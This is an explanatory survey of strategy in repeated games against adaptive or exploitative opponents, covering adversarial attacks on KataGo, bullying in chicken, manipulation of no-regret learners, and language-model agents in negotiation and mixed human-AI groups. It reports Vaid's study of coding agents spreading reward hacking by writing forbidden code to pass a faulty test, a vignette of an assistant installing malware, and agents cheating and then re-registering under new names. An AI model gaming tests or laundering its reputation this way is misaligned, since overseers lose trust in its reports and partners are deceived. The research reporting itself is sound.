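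In a 2024 follow-up, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defenses, including repeated training against such attackers and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations of the same trick. KataGo's years of winning against strong opponents had shown very little about how it would do against one looking for its weaknesses. A player facing a highly rated program therefore shouldn't assume that equilibrium play is their best option, and the program's owner shouldn't treat its rating as a measure of safety.

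### Allowing for hostile opponents in other games

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who wants to win and one who wants to hurt the player choose the same moves. In other games the two can behave very differently, and a player who prepares for only one can do badly against the other. Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise in *Safe Equilibrium*. With probability ε the opponent does whatever hurts the player most, and otherwise it plays a best response to the player's strategy. The player plays a best response to this mixture.

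His first example is chicken, in which two drivers head for a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10 percent of the time, and in one equilibrium both drivers go straight 10 percent of the time.

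A hostile driver always goes straight, even though he also loses 10 in a crash. If 5 percent of drivers are hostile, rational drivers go straight about 5.3 percent of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 10 percent. The player can then still go straight 10 percent of the time. If more than 10 percent of drivers are hostile, the player should always swerve.

The best strategy can also lie between the ordinary equilibrium strategy and the most cautious one. In a game where a defender protects one of three targets, Ganzfried finds that the defender should use the equilibrium strategy if the chance of a hostile attacker is below about 31 percent, the most cautious strategy if it is above about 57 percent, and a third strategy if it is between the two.

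A player who has a model of the opponent can use it in place of the hostile part. This extends the restricted Nash response to non-zero-sum games and games with more than two players. Ganzfried also notes that an opponent who seems irrational may value the outcomes differently than the player thinks.

A safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard in general as finding an ordinary equilibrium. A safe equilibrium also relies on rational opponents to adjust to the hostile ones. In the chicken example, rational drivers have to go straight less often because 5 percent of drivers are hostile. If they don't know about the hostile drivers and still go straight 10 percent of the time, drivers overall go straight 14.5 percent of the time, and the player should always swerve.

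## Adapting without being exploited when interests partly agree

Equilibrium play is a safe fallback in zero-sum games, but games in which the players share some interests usually have no fallback that good. Chicken is an example. The payoffs used here are milder than in Ganzfried's version, and the player's payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent yields | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
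| Player goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player can guarantee at most 1 a round, by always yielding, which is a third of what each side gets if both yield. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side goes straight and the other yields. In the third, each side goes straight half the time and averages 2, but a player who does this against an opponent who always goes straight averages only 0.5. If each player acts according to the equilibrium they like best, both go straight and crash every round.

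Always yielding also invites bullying, because an opponent who expects it will go straight. An agent that always best-responds to its opponent's apparent strategy has the same problem. It yields to anyone who keeps going straight, so opponents gain by pretending to be scripts. A restricted Nash response limits losses below the game value, which doesn't help when the danger is settling for a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

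### Fifty rounds against a bully

Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds and the opponent goes straight from the start. The opponent may be a script that always goes straight, or a strategic bully who gives up after five crashes, after which both sides yield. The player can yield throughout and earn 50 points, or go straight for five rounds and then yield.

Resisting loses the player 5 points, because each crash scores 0 instead of 1. If the bully is strategic, the player then scores 3 instead of 1 in each of the other 45 rounds, a gain of 90. Resisting therefore raises the player's expected score unless scripts make up more than about 94 percent of the opponents who start this way.

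| Rounds | Crashes before a strategic bully gives up | Payoff from a crash | Resist unless scripts make up more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 94% |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| 50 | 33 | 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | −10 | 39% |

The plan fails against a bully who has worked out that the player will yield from round 6. The bully then keeps going straight and earns 4 a round from that point on instead of 3. When each side might outlast the other, the game becomes a war of attrition, like the one between a chain store and a returning entrant.

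The payoffs after one side gives up then matter a great deal. Suppose 40 rounds remain after the current one. Another crash loses the player 1 point but could gain it 2 points in each of those rounds, so it is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 80 chance of making the bully give up. The bully loses 3 points by crashing again instead of making peace, and winning would earn it only 1 point a round more than peace, so it needs at least a 3 in 40 chance of making the player give up.

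If the bully instead expected the player to go straight forever after winning, it would have less to lose by fighting on, so a chance of 1 in 120 would be enough to justify it. A player who resists should therefore make it clear that it will yield if the bully does.

Some opponents can read the player's program before the match, so they know exactly how long it will resist. The player might then choose between a program that gives in to persistent bullies and one that copies the opponent's last move. Strategic opponents bully the first program, which earns about 1 point a round. They yield to the second until the last round, because going straight gains them 1 point and then loses them at least 2 when the program copies the move. The copying program therefore earns about 3 points a round from strategic opponents and almost nothing from a script that always goes straight. It does better overall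 than the first program if such scripts make up less than two thirds of opponents.

A milder punishment can work too. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* describes how to find behavior that punishes the other player enough while lowering the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. In this game, the player could respond to an opponent who goes straight by going straight only 60 percent of the time in the next round. An opponent who always goes straight then averages 1.6 a round, and one who alternates averages 2.9. Both would do better by yielding. The player now gets 0.4 a round from a script instead of nothing, which raises the limit on the share of scripts from 67 to 77 percent.

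### Leaders and followers

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) calls an agent a follower if it looks for a best response as though its play did not affect the opponent, and a leader if it takes the follower's reaction into account. The followers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the best one. There were two versions, one that remembered its own last action and one that remembered no past actions.

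Littman and Stone tested two leader strategies. Bully always takes the action that earns it the most if the opponent best responds. Godfather chooses a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves. It plays its half of the pair if the opponent played the other half in the previous round, and otherwise holds the opponent to no more than the opponent could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

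The table shows each strategy's average payoff against the learner that remembered its last action, over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. In all three games, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. In the assurance game, each player does best by matching the other's choice.

| Game | Another such learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
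| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Godfather taught the learner with memory to cooperate in every game. Against the learner without memory, Godfather earned only about 1.4 in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because that learner couldn't connect a punishment with its own earlier move. Littman and Stone point out that an agent may therefore gain by convincing a leader that it is too simple to be worth threatening.

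Bully clearly did better than Godfather only in chicken, and that result depends on its opponent being a follower. Two Bullies crash in every round, while two Godfathers cooperate.

Other leader strategies control how the two players' payoffs relate. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies strategies that let one player unilaterally enforce such a relationship, for example equal payoffs. In the chicken game above, copying the opponent's last move comes close to equalizing payoffs, since the opponent can never finish more than 3 points ahead. But equal payoffs can also be low, and against a constant bully, copying leaves both players with almost nothing.

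### Regret and what it leaves out

Researchers often judge learning algorithms by their regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves and what the algorithm earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over a long game, whatever the opponent does.

Regret can be misleading in chicken because it treats the opponent's moves as given, so a player can earn far more than another and still have higher regret. In the 50-round example, a player who always yields to a strategic bully earns 50 and has zero regret, since going straight would have earned nothing against the same moves. A player who resists for five rounds earns 135 but has a regret of 45, since going straight throughout would have earned 180 against the moves this player faced.

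*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure of regret that accounts for how opponents would have responded to different play. By this measure, always yielding falls 85 points short of resisting. The new measure is harder to minimize, but algorithms based on it reached better cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt.

An opponent can profit from knowing that it faces a no-regret learner. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that, under mild assumptions, it can earn arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner best respond. It does this by playing a strategy to which the learner has one clearly best reply, because a no-regret learner can give worse replies in only a tiny share of rounds. The Stackelberg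 value in the chicken game is 4, so a bully can earn close to 4 a round and hold any no-regret learner to about 1.

An opponent can sometimes earn even more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this with a game like the one below, in which the opponent chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
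| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0.

Suppose the learner always takes the action with the best total so far, and the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Middle's total falls to −500. In the second half, Left's total soon drops below zero, and Middle's total needs all 500 rounds to return to zero. Right therefore has the best total until almost the end, so the learner plays it, and the opponent averages nearly 1 a round over the whole game.

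The learner ends with almost no regret, since no single action would have done much better over all 1,000 rounds. But Middle would have earned it 1 point more in every round when it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works in long games against several popular no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, because these mostly choose the action with the best record so far.

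A stronger standard, called no swap regret, prevents this. For each action, the learner must do about as well as if it had switched to the best alternative in every round where it took that action. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner. In chicken, though, the opponent can still get 4. Finding the best way to manipulate a learner may be computationally intractable, as *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) argues, but in chicken the opponent only has to repeat one move.

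### Algorithms for several kinds of opponent

*AWESOME* presents an algorithm that compares an opponent's moves in consecutive blocks of rounds. It was the first algorithm guaranteed, in all finite repeated games, both to learn a best response if the other players eventually choose their actions with fixed probabilities and to reach a Nash equilibrium when it plays against copies of itself.

One learning algorithm starts by playing an equilibrium calculated in advance and adapts only when the observed moves don't fit it. If the other players then seem to be changing their play, the algorithm restarts from scratch. It tests the moves in blocks of rounds, and the blocks grow longer and the tests stricter over time, so false alarms eventually stop.

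Neither guarantee protects against bullying. A script that always goes straight has fixed probabilities, so the algorithm learns to yield to it. Two copies of the algorithm playing the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, because that is the only equilibrium of a single round. The proofs also don't show how long learning takes.

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham let the designer choose the class of opponents against which an algorithm must approach the best-response payoff. This class has to be limited, because no algorithm can guarantee a best response to both an unconditional cooperator and grim trigger. Only a defection would tell them apart, and grim trigger never cooperates again after one. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) reach a similar negative result for partners who are also adapting, in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate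 with Adaptive Partner Strategies*.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, also require that opponents not profit from bullying. Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), first calculates a fair outcome, defined as the enforceable outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed minimum. In the chicken game above, the fair outcome is for both players to yield, which gives each a gain of 2.

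LAFF then tries four approaches, starting with those that could earn the most, and moves on when its average payoff is too far below the target:

- It learns a best response. It comes back to this approach after trying each type of leadership.
- It leads as a bully, in case the opponent is a follower who will accept any terms.
- It leads towards the fair outcome and punishes departures from it.
- It plays safe and takes its guaranteed minimum.

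While learning a best response, LAFF checks whether it is getting a fair payoff. If it clearly isn't, it stops adapting and enforces the fair outcome. While playing safe, it checks whether the opponent is getting more than its fair share. If so, it returns to enforcement for the rest of the game. Against a script that always goes straight in chicken, LAFF therefore keeps going straight too, and the two keep crashing.

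DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average shortfall very probably shrinks to zero against three kinds of opponent: fixed rules with a short memory that allow LAFF a fair payoff, learners who follow a steady leader, and hostile opponents who don't earn more than their fair share. The shortfall is measured against a different standard for each kind. If a fair outcome can be enforced, bullies fall further behind their fair payoff with every round. But halving LAFF's average shortfall can take about eight times as many rounds, so the guarantee is of little use in a 50-round match.

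They also ran a tournament of eight algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The table shows average payoffs for three of them, combining the results from both sides of each game.

| Algorithm | Against Bully | Against Q-learning | Against LAFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| LAFF | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Once the opponent is playing Bully, Q-learning earns more than LAFF does. LAFF's advantage comes earlier, when the opponent is choosing its algorithm. An opponent that expects Q-learning does best by choosing Bully, while one that expects LAFF does best by choosing LAFF. This advantage is small, since another learning algorithm came within 0.02 of LAFF's result against itself.

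Bully against Q-learning is also a stable pairing, and if both owners choose Bully, both do badly. In three of the 11 games, LAFF kept falling further behind its targets, even against some opponents who weren't exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Tewari also warn that a fixed standard of fairness may stop LAFF from cooperating with an opponent whose standard is different but reasonable.

### Designing an algorithm around a prior

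*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) starts from a prior over what the opponent wants. The player commits to a learning algorithm, and the opponent, who knows the algorithm, chooses the sequence of moves that is best for itself. Each algorithm in effect offers the opponent a menu of long-run average outcomes. The player tries to design a menu from which each type of opponent will pick an outcome the player likes.

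If the algorithm must be no-regret, they can calculate the best one efficiently. This algorithm offers each type an outcome and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from that outcome. Without the no-regret restriction, their method is efficient only if the game is small or there are few types, and they prove that a key step is computationally hard in general. They also cite earlier work showing that multiplicative weights can be a poor choice whatever the prior, because in some games another algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some.

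Requiring a learner to have no regret can lower its payoff. In chicken, a strategic opponent who knows the algorithm can hold any no-regret learner to about 1 a round, while the copying program gets 3. The copying program fails the requirement because it keeps crashing into a script that always goes straight. A player who expects mostly scripts should use a no-regret algorithm, but one whose opponents will study its algorithm may do much better without that requirement.

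Full protection is harder with more than two players. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an efficient algorithm that nobody could manipulate in any game would also give an efficient way to approximate Nash equilibria. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists.

### Language models in repeated negotiation

Negotiators' interests also partly agree, since they both need a deal but want different prices. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate with the same opponent over many episodes. In one game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer could pay up to 63, so a deal divided 20 between them. Neither knew the other's limit, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

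Liu and colleagues tried seven negotiator prompts, including cunning, desperate and fairness-minded ones, and the best choice depended on the opponent. Experience alone didn't help much. When two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiated 20 times with access to the record of earlier episodes, their results in the last five episodes were mostly similar to those in the first five.

Their method makes the model prepare each message in four steps:

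1. The model thinks of several strategies, usually five, and drafts a message for each.
2. A second model studies the record and plays the part of the opponent. If unsure how the opponent would respond, it assumes a response that favors the player.
3. The two models simulate the rest of the negotiation for each draft.
4. The player sends the draft that led to the best simulated result.

This method adapts fictitious play, a classic learning rule in which a player chooses the best response to the opponent's average past behavior. Liu and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two games and two roles. It improved on ordinary play in all 12 cases and was the best method tested in 11, though sometimes by a very small margin. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning was less reliable and sometimes lowered its earnings. In a second game, where the two sides traded resources,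 their combined gains were highest when both used the method.

The improvement takes a lot of computation. With Gemini, four drafts used about 11 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as ordinary play. Ten drafts used about 29 times as many and earned hardly any more than four.

The method also did well against opponents who were adapting, including some that used other published techniques. But it predicts that opponents will keep acting as they have in the past, so the player follows the opponent's lead. If a seller has insisted on 60 in every episode, the simulated seller will probably insist on 60 too, and accepting will look like the best option. The simulation covers only the current episode, so it leaves out what a refusal might gain in later ones.

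The chicken calculation can fill this gap. Suppose 20 episodes remain and the seller demands 60, which leaves the buyer with 3 per episode. Refusing three times costs the buyer 9. If the seller then settles for 53, the buyer gains 7 in each of the remaining 17 episodes, or 119. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if there is at least about an 8 percent chance that the seller will give in. But the buyer can't see the seller's cost, and a seller whose cost is 58 will never agree to 53.

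## Mixed groups of people, language models and bots

On a game server or trading platform, a player often meets a new partner in each match. The player's prior about each partner is then the mix of people, language models and scripts on the platform, and a small change in that mix can change the best move.

### When the mix decides the move

At the second-to-last move of the doubling centipede game, the player can take $1.60 or pass. If the player passes, a partner drawn at random from the platform either takes, which leaves the player $0.80, or passes, which gives the player $6.40. As before, passing earns more on average if the partner passes with a probability above 1/7, or 14.3 percent.

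Suppose 5 percent of partners are scripts that always pass, language models pass 57 percent of the time, and everyone else takes. If 15 percent of partners are language models, the chance of a pass is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.57, or 13.6 percent, so the player should take. If 17 percent are language models, the chance is 14.7 percent and the player should pass.

A mistake this close to the threshold costs little, since passing earns an average of $1.56 in the first case and $1.62 in the second. Wrong assumptions can matter more. For example, the 57 percent is Claude Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate in Affonso's games, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 68 percent.

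| Change to the assumptions | Share of language models above which passing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Language models pass 45 percent of the time | 20.6% |
| Language models pass 68 percent of the time | 13.7% |
| There are no scripts | 25.1% |
| Everyone else passes 5 percent of the time | 8.7% |
| Everyone else passes 10 percent of the time | Passing pays even with no language models |

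The result depends most on the assumption that everyone else takes rather than passes. But in McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, a quarter of the students who reached the last move passed. A new partner might pass less often, since those students had already passed once, but a 10 percent chance of passing would be enough to change the result.

The calculation also gives the partner only one chance to pass. In the full four-move game with 15 percent language models, anyone who passes at move 2 must be a script or a language model. If each language model has a 57 percent chance of passing at every move, regardless of its earlier moves, such a partner passes again with a probability of 73 percent. A player who moves first and passes twice then averages 83 cents, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. If instead 57 percent of the language models always pass and the rest never do, the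 average is $1.04. The overall pass rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

### Players who react to the mix

The example also assumes that each type plays the same way whatever the mix. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that this assumption can be very wrong. In each of 40 rounds, 20 players chose between two roads. If n players choose a road, the trip takes 20 + 4n minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each round, a message recommended the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers might switch to it.

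The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. In all-agent groups, nearly all avoided the recommended road, often explaining that others would crowd it. They stayed together on the other road and averaged about 96 minutes, while groups of people split almost evenly between the two roads and averaged 62 minutes.

The mixed groups had 5, 10 or 15 agents, with eight groups of each kind. People knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones.

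| Agents among 20 players | People taking the recommended road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | People's average guess of the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 67% |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 69% |

With all 15 agents on one road and all 5 people on the other, the trips would take 80 and 40 minutes, so people came close to the best they could do. In all-human groups, only 51 percent had followed the recommendation. If people and agents had behaved as they did in separate groups, groups with 10 agents would have been 23 percentage points away from an even split on average, but they were only 9 points away.

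People learned to exploit the agents' habit without knowing how common agents were. Their guesses of the agents' share barely changed as the true share rose from 25 to 75 percent. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people taking the recommended road rose from 62 percent in the first few rounds to 95 percent in the last ten. People needed to know only how likely each move was, as Rosenthal advised.

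The agents' behavior depended on the model and its settings. In larger, agent-only groups, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the same warning when it could reason first. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged about 90 minutes with its default reasoning, even without the warning in the message.

Groups that run on a single model can also lack the variety of human groups. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on networks from an earlier experiment with people. They focused on Llama 4, which matched people most closely of the nine models. On a regular grid, Llama 4 agents cooperated 29 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. But the agents differed less from one another. Their individual cooperation rates had a standard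 deviation of 7 percentage points, while people's had one of 17. If the rates follow a bell curve, about one person in six cooperated in more than 54 percent of rounds, but almost no Llama agent did.

The researchers then replaced 20 percent of the agents with players who chose at random, because some people in the original experiment may have done so. On fixed networks, the fluctuations in cooperation then looked more like those in the human data. The results were mixed when players' neighbors changed every round, and the models still responded to their neighbors differently from how people did. A prior based on the models' average would therefore roughly predict how the group behaves but would be wrong about many of its members.

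### Conventions and cheating that spread

A few committed players can change how everyone else plays. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with a game in which randomly paired agents each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last few rounds. Once a group of copies of one model had settled on a letter, they added committed agents that always named a different letter.

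The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 70B to 67 percent with Llama 2 70B, and it depended on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one letter without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the threshold for people was about 25 percent.

In the Llama 3 groups of 48, 2 percent is a single committed agent. The others remembered three rounds. If they had copied the letter they had seen most often, each would have switched only after seeing the new letter at least twice in three rounds, which had about a 1 in 750 chance of happening. The committed agent's persistence can therefore explain very little of the change, and the model's own preference for the new letter probably caused most of it. These models are old, but anyone testing a current one should try to convert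 the group in both directions, from each letter to the other.

Cheating can spread too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record that marked it as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

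Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method that passes the test. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

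Testing these agents one at a time would have put the share of cheaters at 7 percent, a badly wrong estimate for a team. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, so restarting an agent may remove most of the effect. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

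Vaid's agents were teammates working on a task, so a profitable defection may not spread the same way among opponents. A player on a platform that publishes match records should at least check whether defections become more common after a successful one appears in the records.

### Revealing or hiding a machine

A bot's owner can often choose whether to reveal that it is a bot. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this choice in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), using a game in which one person, the selector, has 10 points and two possible partners. The selector can keep the points or give them to one partner, who receives 30 and decides how many to return. Before choosing, the selector can ask both partners a question. The bots ran on GPT-4o and returned about 19 points on average, while people returned about 11.

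When identities were hidden, selectors chose bots 41 percent of the time and people 45 percent. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, so selectors could in principle have told them apart. But selectors expected about 14 points from bots and 13 from people, because they partly attributed the bots' generosity to people and people's lower returns to bots.

In a second experiment, icons showed which partners were bots. Selectors preferred people in the first two rounds, by 53 to 36 percent, but preferred bots in the second half of the ten-round game, by 54 to 39 percent. In an 18-round version, selectors eventually chose bots more often even when identities were hidden, but they also became more likely to keep their points.

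The owner of a generous bot therefore loses by revealing it in a match of one or two rounds, but probably gains in a longer series. A stingy bot does better if it stays hidden, because it can then benefit from the good behavior of others. But if the owners of all the generous bots reveal them, an unlabeled account becomes more likely to be a stingy bot.

The disadvantage of being labeled as AI doesn't always fade. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three people divide 12 points, with any two able to make a deal. Everyone was human, but some players were labeled as AI to the others. In groups where only some players had this label, those players earned about 18 percent less per round, and the gap changed little over ten rounds. The gap was nearly twice as large when one player had the label as when two did.

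Most of the gap arose because these players received smaller shares in the deals they joined, and the rest because they were left out of deals more often. Telling the group that the AI was acting on a person's behalf made little difference. The results may differ from those of Jiang and colleagues because the players labeled as AI were people, so the other players had no better behavior to discover.

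Labels seem to matter less in some group settings. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a bot played a public goods game in which players saw only the group's overall contributions. The group's behavior predicted how much people cooperated, but the bot's label did not. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports no significant difference in wealth or satisfaction when people could see which members of their network were bots.

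AI teammates can influence a group even when people don't recognize them as AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put AI teammates into three-person discussions without telling the participants, who had little success in spotting them. Teammates told to be contrary made the discussion worse and left people feeling less safe speaking up, while supportive ones improved it.

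Language models also respond to what they believe about a partner's identity. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two others, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents favored members of their own group. This bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, but they also report that it can return when agents are unsure whether a partner is human. A person may therefore benefit from telling a language model that they are human, but only if the model believes it, and a scripted bot can make the same claim.

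Showing agents which model family the others belong to can make cooperation worse. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran cooperative games with 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. When the family labels were visible, agents split into groups by label and used 55 percent more tokens to reach a decision. Neither happened when the labels were hidden.

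Similarity can also help two agents cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling a model its partner makes similar decisions can lead it to cooperate, but models differ greatly in how they respond. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that telling a model it is playing against itself increases cooperation in some cases and reduces it in others. Someone running a mixed group would have to test the effect of such statements on the models in it.

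### One reputation for many copies

If partners know which model an account runs, they can learn faster, because its moves are also evidence about every other account that runs the same model. In the earlier example, telling the 63 percent type from the 28 percent type took about 11 rounds. If 11 people each play one round against a different copy and share what they saw, they have about as much evidence after a single round, provided the copies follow the same rule and make their random choices independently.

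A single defection can also damage every copy's reputation. Suppose a model is equally likely to be reliable, cooperating in 95 percent of last rounds, or unreliable, cooperating in half of them. One last-round defection multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by 0.05/0.50, so the probability that it is reliable drops from 50 to 9 percent for all copies. If another account has only a 60 percent chance of running this model, and a 50 percent chance of being reliable if it runs something else, the probability that it is reliable drops to 25 percent.

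With Row and Column's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, defecting against a cooperative partner gains half a point in that round. If 100 copies each have 20 rounds of cooperation ahead of them, and the defection ends all that cooperation, they lose 2,000 points in total. A developer who cares about every copy therefore has a strong reason to prevent the defection. But the owner of just one copy, which is about to finish its last match, gains half a point from defecting and loses nothing.

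Tirole (1996) models the same problem in human groups in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his model, others see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by what the group has done. A member's reason to behave well therefore depends partly on the group's past, and stereotypes can arise from that history even if the members have no trait in common.

The weight the group's record deserves depends on how alike its members are. This can be estimated from Ezaki and colleagues' data on groups that saw only the previous day's travel times. GPT agents took the less crowded road 71 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation between agents of 9 percentage points, when chance alone would produce 8. People averaged 51 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points, when chance alone would produce only 9.

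An estimate of a player's next choice can combine the player's own record with the group average, counted as a number of imaginary rounds. A common formula for this number is m(1 − m)/v − 1, where m is the group average and v is the variance between players after subtracting the part due to chance. This gives about 4 rounds for people and at least 60 for the GPT agents. If a player took the less crowded road in 9 of its first 10 rounds, the estimate for the next round is about 79 percent for a person but no more than 74 percent for an agent. These agents had nearly identical prompts, so the number would be lower for copies whose owners gave them different instructions.

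People may generalize too broadly about AI. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants judged AIs in general more harshly when the assistant was an AI, but didn't judge humans in general more harshly when it was a person. They were reacting to a story, not making choices in a game. If people react the same way to real opponents, a defection by one company's model could lower trust in another company's model that behaves differently.

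*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent, or whoever controls it, can build up a good reputation, cheat on one large deal and return under a new name to escape the resulting bad reputation. If partners refuse to cooperate with a new account for its first six rounds, and cooperation is worth 1 point a round, the agent loses about 6 points by starting again, so cheating is worthwhile whenever it gains more than that. If partners can identify the underlying model, the bad record carries over to the new account, but also to every honest user of that model.

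*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language models. The groups had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with cooperative preferences and some with selfish ones. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, gives a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to meet that partner again. It can also pass on gossip, which other agents use to update their assessments.

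| Version | Cooperation in the final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93% |
| No gossip | 90% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% |
| Neither | 9% |

Most of the benefit came from agents keeping their own assessments of the partners they had met. Gossip added little more, perhaps because about 90 percent of it was positive.

RepuNet scores individual agents rather than models. That suited these groups because every agent ran on the same model, so a score for the model would not have distinguished them. On a platform where copies of a model behave alike but models differ, a record for each model would give useful estimates sooner than a record for each agent. A platform that can verify which model each account runs could keep both records and combine them with the formula above.
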